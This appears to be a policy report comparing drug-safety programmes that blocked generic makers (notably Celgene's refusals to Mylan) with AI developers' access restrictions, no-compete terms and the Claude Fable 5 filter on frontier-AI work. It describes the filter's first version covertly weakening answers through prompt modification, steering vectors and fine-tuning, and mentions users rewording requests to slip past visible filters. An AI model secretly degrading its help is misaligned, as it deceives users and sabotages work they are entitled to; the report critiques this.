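# Safety-justified access restrictions as competitive moats in AI markets

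## Restricted drugs, restricted AI models and the question of entrenchment

Safety-justified access restrictions limit who may obtain a product or what they may do with it, and a company or regulator defends them as protection against harm. They have long been common for dangerous medicines, and AI companies now apply them to their strongest models. They can also keep competitors out, because a competitor often needs the established product to make its own. A restriction that does this gives the established company a moat, which is an advantage that protects it from competition for reasons other than a better or cheaper product.

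In 2014 the generic drug maker Mylan sued Celgene over two of its drugs, Thalomid and Revlimid. Thalomid is thalidomide, which caused birth defects in thousands of children when doctors first prescribed it decades ago. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, summarised the complaint in *Federal Trade Commission's Brief as Amicus Curiae*, an outsider's submission to the court. Mylan alleged that Celgene's distribution limits closed the usual channels for buying samples, and that Celgene then refused to sell them to Mylan directly.

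In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with filters that stop customers from using it to develop frontier models, the most capable models of the time. In its *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, Anthropic said it feared speeding up other developers who might lack its safeguards. It also described the filters as a way to enforce its terms of service, which already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models. Celgene and Anthropic could both cite a hazard as a reason for refusing would-be competitors.

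### How a generic drug reaches the market

A company with a new drug must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, that the drug is safe and effective, which takes animal studies and clinical trials. A generic maker doesn't have to repeat them, because the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 lets it file an abbreviated new drug application that relies on the brand company's studies. Its copy must match the original in active ingredient, strength and dosage form, among other things, and must be bioequivalent. This generally means that the copy delivers the same amount of the active ingredient in the same amount of time, according to *Generic Drug Development* (2019) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

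To prove this, the generic maker needs a limited quantity of the brand-name product, called the reference sample. In the usual test, volunteers take both versions and researchers compare the levels of the drug in their blood. Generic makers ordinarily buy the reference sample from wholesalers.

A generic maker may run its tests while the brand's patents are still in force, because Congress did not want testing and review to prolong a monopoly after the patents had ended. A firm that cannot get samples loses this head start. Buyers also lose discounts, which the FTC found are typically 20 to 30 percent when the first generic arrives and 85 percent or more once others follow.

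Since 2007 the FDA has had explicit power to require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for a drug when the usual labelling is not enough to ensure that its benefits outweigh its risks. A REMS is a safety programme run by the drug's maker. Some only require the company to inform patients and doctors. The strictest conditions are called elements to assure safe use (ETASU), and the FDA describes six kinds in *What's in a REMS?*. Prescribers may need training or certification, and so may pharmacies. The drug may be available only in certain settings, such as hospitals. Patients may have to join a registry, accept monitoring, or show that a safe condition holds before they receive the drug, such as a negative pregnancy test for a drug that causes birth defects.

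According to GAO, 74 REMS covering 523 drugs were active in March 2019. Generic makers had to use 143 of those drugs as references for their tests, and 64 of the 143 already had at least one approved generic. A REMS therefore does not rule out competition. But limits on distribution can prevent generic makers from buying samples through wholesalers, so they have to ask the brand company, which has the most to lose from agreeing. Congress anticipated this problem in the 2007 law, which forbids companies to use a REMS to block or delay a generic's approval. In 2019, after years of complaints about withheld samples, Congress added the CREATES Act, which lets generic makers sue to obtain samples.

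### How developers sell AI models, and why rivals want them

An AI model like those behind Claude or ChatGPT consists largely of a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts during training on text and other data. What a customer receives depends on whether the developer shares the weights.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells only the use of them. Individuals mostly subscribe to an app. Programmers and businesses use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive answers. They pay by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its newest models would cost $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million tokens received. Five months earlier, Fable 5 had cost $10 and $50,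 according to *Behold Mythos!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

The developer of a closed model has more control over its use than any drug company has over a pill after selling it. Every request reaches the developer's systems, so the developer can screen it, refuse it or pass it to a weaker model. When Fable 5's filters trigger in an app, the user gets an answer from an older model and a notice of the switch. Through the API, the request fails by default and the programmer receives a code giving the reason.

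An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer can attach a licence but cannot screen what people ask the model on their own computers or take back the copies.

In late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make the leading closed models. Meta and xAI compete with them, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, are prominent among open-weight developers. Any of these companies can be both an incumbent, meaning an established company that controls a product, and a rival that wants access to another company's product.

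A rival may want access to a model simply to see how its own compares. Crouse (2025) reported in *Claude API Controversy* that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access in August 2025 after learning that OpenAI engineers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to test GPT-5 before launch. OpenAI called its use "industry standard". Anthropic said this use broke the terms of service but promised to leave access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations, according to The American Bazaar.

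Other companies want to build products on the model, as did the coding start-up Windsurf, which lost its access to Claude before OpenAI did. Others want to use it for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Models also now write much of the code that AI research requires, so a laboratory may want to use a competitor's model in its own research. Anthropic aimed its June filters at this last use. The examples in its system card are the software that prepares and runs large training jobs, and the design of specialised chips.

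These rivals depend less on access than a generic drug maker does. US law requires a generic maker to compare its drug with the brand drug before approval, so it cannot get approved without a sample. No US regulator requires an AI developer to test its model against a competitor's before selling it, and a developer who cannot use one model can often buy access to another. How much a refusal hurts an AI developer therefore depends on how good the alternatives are.

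### Five kinds of AI restriction

An access restriction on an AI model can be a contract term, a technical measure or a government rule. Five kinds matter for competition:

- No-compete terms and safeguards forbid customers to use a model or its outputs to build competing models or products, and may back the ban with filters like those on Fable 5.
- Distillation limits aim to stop customers from training their own models on another model's outputs; Fable 5 hands certain requests of this sort to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).
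- Vetted access reserves a model, or its riskier abilities, for users whom the developer or a government has approved, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but open only to organisations that pass its verification programmes.
- Licensing and review give a government a say before or during release, as when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to customers approved by the Trump administration, which O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, described as part of an unprecedented vetting of AI products.
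- Evaluator limits narrow what outside testers and researchers may examine, and Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, gave an example in which the UK's AI Security Institute had no part in testing an Anthropic model before release.

### Protection, entrenchment, or both

On one reading, these restrictions are meant to prevent harm, as they appear to be. Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release its first Mythos model to the general public because it was so capable at hacking, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Two months later, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, without the filters on Fable 5, could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. The US government was concerned enough to keep Mythos 5 off the market for two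 weeks, but its judgement was not fully independent, since officials had grown more concerned after Anthropic's own warnings. A company that turns away paying customers over risks like these gives up revenue, but this is only weak evidence of good faith, since a drug company that refuses to sell samples also gives up a sale.

The filter on frontier AI development has weaker support than the filters on hacking and biology. Anthropic wrote that it was still uncertain how severe the risks of faster AI development were. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported the company's estimate that the restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. A share this small means that nearly all customers are unaffected, but it is also what one would expect if the restriction fell almost entirely on potential rivals.

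On the other reading, safety is a pretext for holding those rivals back. The first version of the filter weakened the model's answers without telling the user, which drew fierce criticism. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would advance anyway and the imbalance of power would grow. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, objected that Anthropic applied its safety policies unevenly. Anthropic apologised for the secrecy within days and made the switch to a weaker model visible, but it continued to limit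 its models. In November, *Claude Fable 5.2 et Mythos 5.2 lancés en même temps par Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company had deliberately held back some capabilities of its newest models.

Howard's point is the hardest for Anthropic to answer. The software developer Simon Willison's weblog carried a proposal to reverse the rule, so that the laboratory with the best model would stop using it for frontier research and everyone else would have access to it. That would make more sense than Anthropic's rule if the only concern were the pace of AI development. Anthropic was particularly concerned about developers who might build equally dangerous systems without matching safeguards, and limiting others' access is at least the right kind of measure for that. But the filters, as Anthropic described them, sort requests by subject, so they refuse to help with a training run whether the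 laboratory asking is careful or careless.

Much of this argument is about why a company imposed a limit, but entrenchment depends on whether rivals end up weaker, later or absent. Someone can know the company's motive and still know very little about the effect on rivals, or the reverse. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz allowed that Anthropic's reasons might be partly competitive and partly about safety, and he thought them legitimate either way. Even if he is right, a rival that needed the model is no better off.

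The drug programmes show how a restriction imposed for genuine safety reasons can entrench an incumbent. The FDA requires a REMS because the hazard is real, and requiring a pregnancy test before a patient takes thalidomide would be sensible even if no generic maker existed. But the distribution limits that come with such rules can cut off the supply of samples to generic makers.

A restriction can also be necessary even if it helps the company that asks for it. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency license AI development above a certain scale of capabilities. Such a licence would cost an established company less, relative to its size, than it would cost a newcomer. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, finds support in the history of drug regulation both for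 the view that licensing would bring stronger scrutiny and for the view that it would favour incumbents. FDA approval helped turn a trade full of quack remedies into a market for tested medicines, but it also created barriers to competition between drug companies.

Sometimes a regulator can keep the protection and remove most of the harm to rivals. The FDA has reviewed generic makers' plans for handling dangerous samples and, when it found the precautions adequate, told the brand company in writing that the REMS did not prevent a sale. In an early tally, the FDA counted 21 such letters. The letters left the rules for patients unchanged and removed the brand company's safety reason for refusing to sell, but they did not require it to sell.

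## What the drug cases show and the five questions they supply

The FDA's letters left brand companies free to refuse a sale, and generic makers often accused them of doing so.

### How a safety programme blocks a copy

The strictest drug safety programmes (REMS) limit who may handle a drug. GAO found that 35 of the 74 REMS active in March 2019 required the company to make sure that pharmacies and other dispensers were specially certified before it supplied them. Wholesalers may then have no samples to sell to generic makers. A generic maker typically needs only 1,500 to 5,000 units of the brand drug, according to *FDA Begins Naming Firms Accused of Stalling Generic Competitors*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

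The generic maker must now ask the brand company to sell it the drug. The brand company can refuse, reply that its safety programme forbids the sale, or seem willing but keep asking for more documents. Meanwhile, the generic maker cannot run its bioequivalence test, so it cannot give the FDA a complete application to approve. Unlike a patent, a refusal to sell has no end date, which is why the FTC warned that such conduct could preserve a monopoly indefinitely.

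A generic maker that got samples could still need the brand company's cooperation. If the drug had ETASU, the law required the brand and generic makers to run one shared safety system, so they had to agree on costs, confidentiality and liability before the FDA could approve the generic. One generic maker told GAO that its negotiations lasted almost two years. The FDA could waive the requirement, but by 2019 it had granted only three of the 13 waivers companies had requested since 2007.

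Brand companies also limited distribution of drugs for which the FDA had ordered no such limits. Actelion, which makes drugs for a lung disease, openly defended this in a 2012 court filing. *Lost Prescription Drug Savings from Use of REMS Programs*, by the economic consultant Alex Brill (2014), quotes the company's argument that its right not to do business with potential rivals "exists independently of those restrictions". On that argument, Actelion did not need a safety reason to refuse to sell to them.

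### A prohibition without a remedy

The 2007 ban on using a REMS to block or delay a generic did not require brand companies to sell samples, and it gave generic makers no right to sue for them. The first House version of the 2007 law would have made brand companies sell samples at fair market value, and a bill that the Senate passed in 2012 contained a similar requirement, according to Brill. Congress dropped both provisions before enactment. A company could also avoid the ban by giving another reason for refusing to sell, such as fear of lawsuits or a policy of choosing its own customers.

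The FDA tried to help with its letters. Between 2016 and 2018 it received 22 requests and issued 12 letters. Three of the four generic makers that GAO interviewed said the letters were not useful because nobody could enforce them. Three of the five brand companies said the letters resolved their safety concerns, and two of those three asked generic makers to obtain one. A group representing generic makers complained that the letter had become another hurdle. The letters probably helped when the brand company was worried about safety and achieved little when it had another reason to refuse.

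If a drug had no REMS limits on distribution, the FDA would not review the generic maker's plans. The FDA suggested taking the complaint to the FTC instead, according to the law firm AGG's *Say My Name, Say My Name*. The FTC would have had to prove a violation of competition law, such as monopolisation. By October 2019 it had brought no cases over withheld samples, though it had filed briefs in two private lawsuits. In practice, a generic maker that wanted to force a sale had to bring its own antitrust case, as Mylan did.

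### Celgene and Mylan

*Oral Opinion* (Salas, 2014), an early ruling in Mylan's lawsuit against Celgene, sets out Mylan's allegations. Celgene adopted a strict distribution programme, which later became a REMS, when the FDA approved Thalomid in 1998. Mylan began work on a generic in September 2003 and found that it could not buy samples from wholesalers. It wrote to Celgene through an intermediary in October 2004, and again seven months later. Celgene replied that it did not deal with intermediaries. When Mylan asked directly, Celgene said in December 2005 that it would need the FDA's agreement.

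That took until September 2007, partly because Mylan did not send the FDA detailed test plans until May. The FDA found the plans acceptable. Celgene then said it had concerns "independent of FDA's regulatory oversight" and asked for ten categories of information, including Mylan's insurance and its history of complying with FDA rules. Mylan supplied the information and offered to cover any liability arising from its tests. The companies argued over the terms of that offer until April 2009. In June, Celgene asked for more details of the insurance, and Mylan concluded there was no point in continuing.

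Mylan's attempt to buy Revlimid, a related cancer drug, began in August 2009 and followed a similar course. The FDA accepted Mylan's test plans in July 2013. The following March, Mylan sent Celgene a signed promise to cover liability and set a deadline for the samples. Celgene asked for eight more categories of information. Mylan sued two weeks later, on 3 April 2014, according to *A Duty to Deal?*, a note on the case by the law firm Carlson Caspers.

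In December 2014 Salas allowed the monopolisation claim to go ahead. Companies normally have no duty to supply their rivals, but she found that Mylan's allegations, if true, could support an exception. Mylan alleged, for example, that Celgene had provided the drugs to research organisations while refusing to supply Mylan. She dismissed a separate claim that Celgene had conspired with its distributors, because Mylan had not alleged that the distributors shared Celgene's purpose or knew of it.

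Three years later, Salas indicated that Celgene could probably be liable for its conduct after Mylan's test plans won approval, but not before (Wichert, 2017, *Partial Win Likely For Celgene In Mylan Antitrust Suit*). This is a sensible place to draw the line, because Celgene had some reason to hesitate over selling a drug that causes birth defects until the FDA had examined the plans, but needed a different reason afterwards.

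The case never reached trial. In 2018 Salas declined to rule for Celgene without one, because the two sides still disputed whether Celgene's conduct was anticompetitive, according to Saiber (2018), one of Mylan's law firms. In 2019, shortly before Bristol-Myers Squibb took it over, Celgene agreed to pay Mylan $62 million, according to Fierce Pharma's *Wiping its slate ahead of BMS buy, Celgene to pay $117M*. It paid another $55 million to settle a class action for consumers, insurers and others who had bought the drugs, according to the law firm Hausfeld (2019). The two drugs earned Celgene $4.5 billion a year, according to a Reuters figure in Life Sciences IP Review's *Celgene settles antitrust class action for $55m*, so the two settlements together equalled nine or ten days of sales.

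It is much harder to say how long the refusals kept generics off the market, because Celgene also had patents. Celgene's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its 2018 accounts, lists at least six companies that notified it of US applications to sell generic Revlimid between September 2016 and May 2018. Such applications need bioequivalence tests, so these companies must have obtained samples of Revlimid. Celgene sued most of them for patent infringement.

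Generic Revlimid arrived in March 2022, with caps on the volume sold until 2026, according to Hagens Berman's *Revlimid Antitrust*, a page from a law firm suing Celgene. The litigation since then has mostly concerned the patent settlements. One group of purchasers included the refusal to supply samples in a wider complaint, but a court dismissed it in June 2024, according to Sanofi's *Defendants' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2024), filed in another case. Law360's *In re Revlimid & Thalomid Purchaser Antitrust Litigation* described this as an escape "for now". The insurer Centene filed a new suit in May 2026, and the table of contents of its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that real generic competition would have begun by 2021 at the latest without the settlements. Even if that is true, Mylan might still have waited years to sell the drug had it received its samples in 2009.

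### How common the problem was, and what it cost

In May 2018 the FDA published a list of drugs for which generic makers had asked for its help in getting samples. The agency had received 164 inquiries about 52 drugs, and Celgene and Actelion appeared to be the most frequent subjects, according to Citeline's *REMS Abuse Website*. An updated version showed 14 inquiries about Actelion's Tracleer and 13 about Revlimid, RAPS reported. By February 2019 the list included 54 drugs, 29 of which had no REMS limits on distribution.

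The list records complaints, and the FDA did not investigate whether they were justified. The agency told GAO that some generic makers might have come to it without first asking the brand company, because they expected difficulties. Two brand companies on the list said they knew of no requests. The FDA removed the list after Congress passed the CREATES Act, explaining in *Access to Product Samples* that the list had served its purpose.

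*Unrealized Savings from the Misuse of REMS and Non-REMS Barriers* (Brill, 2018) estimated that American buyers were losing $13.4 billion a year in savings, based on the FDA's list and a survey of generic makers. The estimate covers 47 drugs with no approved generic and combined yearly sales of about $18.8 billion. For 45 of them, Brill assumed that generics would fill 95 percent of prescriptions at prices 70 to 85 percent below the brand's, with larger discounts for drugs with larger sales. A drug with yearly sales of $500 million falls in the 80 percent band, so the lost savings would be $500 million × 0.95 × 0.80, or $380 million a year. He used lower figures for the other two, which were biologics, drugs made from living cells.

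This estimate probably overstates the cost of withheld samples alone. Brill assumed that nothing else was keeping generics out, so a drug with a valid patent would count in full. The generic makers' trade association paid for the study, and its members answered the survey. On the other hand, he left out seven drugs for which he had no sales figures. He attributed $3.1 billion of the total to drugs with REMS limits and the other $10.3 billion to drugs whose makers had imposed the limits themselves.

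If a hypothetical brand drug has $1 billion in yearly sales and would lose 80 percent of them to generics, each year of delay lets the company keep $800 million in sales, or about $67 million a month. The 80 percent figure is realistic, since brand drugs lose an average of 80 to 90 percent of their market within a year of a generic's arrival, according to Feldman's (2016) testimony to the US Senate. These figures are for sales, not profit, and they treat the loss as immediate, though it would really build up over some months.

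Generic makers have much less to gain. If they sold the same medicine at 85 percent below the brand's price, they would together earn $120 million a year, and buyers would save the other $680 million. The brand company can therefore afford to spend far more on keeping generics out than generic makers can on getting in. If it later had to pay a rival $62 million, as Celgene paid Mylan, one month of delay would more than cover the payment.

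### The five questions

The drug cases suggest five questions to ask about any restriction that keeps a product from a rival. The questions are original to this report, and no court or agency uses them as a set.

1. Dependence: does the rival need the product in order to compete? A generic maker does, because the FDA won't approve its drug without a comparison.
2. Control: does the incumbent decide who gets the product? Celgene did once wholesalers could not supply Thalomid. If a rival can buy from an independent seller, the incumbent's refusal matters much less.
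3. Safety grounds: do they require the refusal? They may have done while nobody had checked Mylan's test plans. Once the FDA had accepted the plans, Celgene could have sold the samples for use under those precautions. A safety reason is a pretext if it does not explain the refusal, or if a narrower measure would deal with the danger.
4. Substitutes: can the rival use something else instead? Mylan could not, because a generic maker has to test against the brand drug as long as that drug is available. Other cancer treatments might be substitutes for a patient, but they were no use for Mylan's tests.
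5. Delay: how long does the restriction hold the rival back, and what is that time worth? Only the time added by the restriction counts. If a valid patent would have kept a generic off the market until 2022 anyway, withholding samples until 2014 may have added nothing.

A refusal does little harm to a rival that does not need the product or can easily replace it, however weak the safety reason. If the rival needs the product and has no substitute, the safety reason matters a great deal. Even a good reason leaves the rival harmed, so someone has to weigh that harm against the danger and look for a way to reduce both.

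None of the questions is about the incumbent's intent. An $800 million reward for delay is a good reason to examine a safety claim closely, but it does not show the claim is false.

### Why an AI refusal is a different case

American drug law encourages copying once a brand company's exclusive rights end. As the FTC explained, the Hatch-Waxman Act balances its help for generic makers by giving brand companies longer patents and, if they sue a generic maker in time, an automatic 30-month hold on the generic's approval. State laws let pharmacists replace a prescribed brand drug with its generic. A brand company that withholds samples therefore obstructs copying that Congress wanted.

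No AI law sets a date after which competitors may copy a model, or helps them copy it. So anyone who objects to an AI restriction first has to explain why a competitor should have access at all. This will be easier for a company that wants to build a medical product on a model than for one that wants to reproduce the model itself.

Drug and AI restrictions also differ in who imposes them. The FDA orders a REMS, while AI companies impose most of their limits themselves, although the US government initially decided who could use GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is only partial, because regulators approve REMS plans but do not create them, as RAPS noted. Celgene held patents on its methods of distributing Revlimid safely, according to Centene. Most of the cost in Brill's estimate came from limits that no regulator had ordered.

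Whether someone independent can check the safety reason matters more. The FDA could check it for a REMS drug, but did not review it when the brand company had imposed the limits itself. Most AI restrictions resemble these company-imposed limits, because the company that refuses a rival usually also decides whether the rival's precautions are good enough, if it considers them at all.

A generic drug maker uses a sample only for comparison. An AI developer can compare its model with a competitor's, but it can also train its model on the competitor's answers. This might save it part of the cost of developing the same abilities, which gives the incumbent a commercial reason to refuse access, unrelated to safety.

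It can also give the incumbent a better safety argument than Celgene had. As GAO explained, a generic version of a drug with ETASU must carry the same conditions for safe use, so patients keep those protections when they switch. A model trained on another model's outputs does not automatically come with the original developer's safeguards. The FDA could address the danger from Mylan's tests by checking how Mylan would run them. An AI company may worry more about what customers will do with the rival's finished model, and a careful testing plan would not prevent that.

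## Judging terms and safeguards that stop customers building rival models

AI companies try to control what rivals build with their models, partly through contracts. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all include a no-compete clause in their terms. In June 2026, Anthropic began enforcing part of its clause automatically with a filter on Claude Fable 5.

### What the clauses forbid

The clauses differ mainly in whether they ban only competing models or all competing products. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with business customers prohibits them from using outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services. Under that clause, customers may still use outputs to build a competing app.

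Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) ban much more. They forbid users from developing any product or service that competes with Anthropic's, and mention AI models only as an example. Anthropic's commercial terms contain an equally broad ban, according to a May 2026 copy from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. The company's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* extend the ban to teachers and school districts.

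| Terms | What a customer may not build |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, business | AI models that compete with OpenAI, using its outputs |
| Google, Gemini API | AI models that compete with Google's |
| Anthropic, consumer | Any competing product or service |
| Anthropic, commercial | Any competing product or service, unless Anthropic approves |
| xAI, consumer | Competing models or services |
| xAI, enterprise | Any product or service similar to xAI's or competing with them |

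Bans on building rival models have few written exceptions. OpenAI's agreement allows for a "Permitted Exception", and earlier versions of its business terms explicitly let customers fine-tune OpenAI's own models and build internal models that sort or classify data. Anthropic's commercial terms allow whatever Anthropic has expressly approved, but the clause gives no criteria for approval. The clause in its consumer terms has no exception.

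A ban on competing products covers more products as the seller enters new markets. Anthropic now sells a programming tool, Claude Code, and a security product, Claude Security, so a company that builds either kind of product on Claude could be in breach. Anthropic doesn't enforce the ban against everyone. The Fable 5 system card reports test results from Cursor, a coding tool that ran Claude and competed with Claude Code. But a company in Cursor's position needs Anthropic to keep approving of it, or at least tolerating it.

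None of the clauses gives safety as a reason. OpenAI's appears in a list that also bans selling API keys, and Anthropic's appears beside a ban on reselling its services. Anthropic already had its clause on rival models in its commercial terms in January 2024, about two years before the risk report that it now cites as the reason for the Fable 5 filter. The clause probably began as ordinary commercial protection, though Anthropic may now have another reason to keep it.

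### Whether courts would enforce the clauses

Customers often break these clauses. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) found that developers had suspended some accounts, but none had gone to court for damages or an injunction. They think developers probably had good reason to hold back, because it is doubtful that courts would enforce the terms.

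Henderson and Lemley's argument begins with ownership. A company that owns the copyright in a work can license it on conditions and sue people who copy it in breach of them. AI companies probably do not own a copyright in their models' outputs, and most do not claim one. OpenAI's agreement gives the customer all of OpenAI's rights in the output, "if any". The model weights may not qualify for copyright either, since a court could regard them as purely functional. Henderson and Lemley compare restrictions on using outputs to a dictionary publisher telling readers how they may use the words they learned from it.

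A developer could still argue that the customer promised not to compete, whoever owns the output. But federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts," some state-law claims, including contract claims, if they would give the seller something like a copyright in material that anyone may copy. Federal courts in different parts of the United States apply this rule differently, so whether a clause survives may depend on where the case is heard. Henderson and Lemley expect no-compete clauses to do worse than clauses against harmful uses, such as spreading disinformation. They also expect federal laws against hacking and breaking digital locks to give developers little help. And a contract binds only those who agreed to it, so someone who trains a model on outputs that a stranger posted online may have broken no promise.

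This is a forecast, and a court could instead treat the clause as an ordinary promise between businesses, particularly if the customer was a large company that had negotiated its contract.

Henderson and Lemley accept that developers would have fewer ways to prevent misuse if their terms were unenforceable, but they would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to ban. Legislation would address the hazard that Anthropic describes better than a no-compete clause. A law against building powerful models without safeguards would apply to any careless company, including one that didn't compete with Anthropic, while the clause restricts all competitors, even careful ones.

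### How a clause can deter without a court

A developer can stop serving a customer without going to court. Anthropic's consumer terms let it suspend access at any time without notice. Under its terms for schools, it may suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is building a competing product, and it is not liable for the resulting losses.

In June 2025 Anthropic cut off nearly all the Claude capacity that the coding start-up Windsurf bought directly, with less than a week's notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that computing capacity was short and Anthropic wanted to keep it for lasting customers. Windsurf then asked its users to connect their own Anthropic accounts. Kaplan did not cite safety, and a safety motive is very unlikely because Anthropic was still willing to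 serve the same people through those accounts. Claude returned to Windsurf in July, after OpenAI's purchase fell through and another coding company, Cognition, bought Windsurf.

Anthropic did rely on its terms when it cut off OpenAI that August. Again, the reason was not safety, and Anthropic was even willing to keep access open for safety evaluations. The case also shows that such terms are a limited deterrent, because OpenAI's engineers had used Claude Code despite the clause. OpenAI could manage without access because it had strong models of its own, and it released GPT-5 within days.

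A smaller company has more to fear from a clause against building rival models. Suppose a start-up pays OpenAI $500,000 a year and uses the outputs to train a competing model. OpenAI's agreement caps most damages at the fees for the previous 12 months, so the start-up would risk about $500,000, or more if it had knowingly broken the clause and this counted as wilful misconduct. Losing access could cost it far more if its main product runs on OpenAI's models. The agreement also sends disputes to private arbitration, so a customer's win would not set a precedent for others.

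Reputation matters too, because investors and potential buyers will ask whether a start-up has kept to its contracts, and many will not want to rely on an untested theory of preemption. Henderson and Lemley cite a news report alleging that a prominent researcher left Google because the company had trained on output from GPT-4, although Google denied training its chatbot on ChatGPT data.

Nobody can count the projects that companies dropped because of these clauses, so the size of the effect is unknown. The effect almost certainly falls most heavily on companies that try to obey their contracts, which makes the clause alone a poorly targeted safety measure. A laboratory that buys access through false accounts, perhaps from a country where an American court judgment has little force, can ignore the clause. Anthropic acknowledged this problem when it justified the Fable 5 filter as a way to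 avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

### The hidden filter on Claude Fable 5

A filter can at least act on people who ignore the contract. Anthropic's first version, released with Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, differed from its filters for hacking and biology because users could not tell when it was active. Anthropic soon removed the description from its system card, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserved it. Anthropic named three methods for weakening the model's answers:

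- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, so the model responds to something other than what the user wrote.
- Steering vectors are sets of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains a small part of the model, or a small addition to it, which in this case would make it worse at the chosen work.

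Early prototypes of these measures made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly. Anthropic disclosed this in the model welfare section of the card because the failures came with signs of apparent distress. It reported that the launch version did not increase those signs.

Anthropic expected the affected 0.03 percent of traffic to come mostly from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. If it had 300,000 business customers, for example, 0.1 percent would be 300 organisations. Far fewer than 300 companies train frontier models, so a filter this narrow could affect all of them and many others. The percentages do not show how many rivals the filter affected or how badly.

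Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had a practical reason to hide when its filter triggered. If users can see when a filter triggers, they can reword a request until it gets through, so the company must block a wider range of requests to catch the same people, including more requests from innocent users. He still thought secrecy was the worse choice, because anyone who got a poor answer about machine learning might suspect sabotage, even if the filter had not triggered. In his view, visibly switching to a weaker model in 0.3 percent of cases, ten times Anthropic's estimate, would do less damage than hidden interference in 0.03 percent.

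He was probably right, because a customer who knows about a refusal can use another model or complain. A customer who receives a deliberately poor answer may build on it, and a rival laboratory could waste weeks on a bad design. In its own card, Anthropic assessed the risk that a misaligned model would undermine research at other AI developers. The hidden filter looks worse in that light, because it was a deliberate, though much milder, version of the same thing.

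The day after the launch, an Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go to Claude Opus 4.8, visibly to the user, and Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. The spokesperson warned that users might see more false alarms while the company refined the new filter. The 0.03 percent estimate was for the hidden version, so it may be too low for the visible one.

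It is less clear which restrictions apply to the models released since then. Anthropic's September system card for Fable 5.1 opens by describing safeguards in areas "such as biology and cybersecurity", and its November announcement of Fable 5.2 also describes safeguards in those two fields. This doesn't show that Anthropic dropped the filter on AI development, because the summary of the Fable 5 card also named only those fields, although the filter was in force and the card described it a few pages later. A company that wants to use Fable 5.2 to develop a model should assume that the no-compete clause still applies, and ask Anthropic about the filter.

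### The objections and how far they hold

Nathan Lambert objected most to Anthropic's handling some risks differently from others. In his newsletter, Interconnects, he accepted that the company was entitled to its visible filters for hacking and biology, even if they were frustrating. He asked why it had not built the same kind of filter for AI research, and concluded that it had mixed reasonable safety policies with "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics". After Anthropic built a visible filter for AI research, Lambert gave it credit for the quick change, which he said dealt with a key concern but did not fully restore trust.

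Lambert's argument from inconsistency was never conclusive. Anthropic may have treated AI development differently because it needed to hide the filter from people trying to evade it, although the same reason would apply to hacking, where Anthropic chose to be open. Lambert's other objection, which the visible filter does not address, was that people studying AI outside the few leading laboratories help to keep the technology safe, so restricting them also harms safety.

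Dean Ball complained that the policy damaged the credibility of safety claims in general by helping those who regard AI safety as a cover for monopoly. According to Mowshowitz, Ball thought Anthropic should have known better but had quickly put things right, and that its remaining measures were crude but basically necessary. The episode still gives outsiders a reason to ask for evidence the next time a developer cites safety, because Anthropic had presented the hidden measures mainly as a safety mechanism and users learned of them from a passage in a 319-page system card.

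Jeremy Howard's objection still applies after the switch to a visible filter, because it concerns who may use the best model, not how the refusal looks. The best reply is that a developer with strong safeguards should stay ahead of developers with weak ones, since holding itself back would only let them catch up. This reply is coherent, but it depends on Anthropic's safeguards being better than its rivals'.

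A commenter on Mowshowitz's post suggested another reason for the filter. If Anthropic trained the model on internal documents, the model might reveal trade secrets when asked how to build a frontier model. This is speculation, but it would explain why Anthropic lets only its own staff use the model for such work. Protecting trade secrets would also be a respectable commercial reason for the filter.

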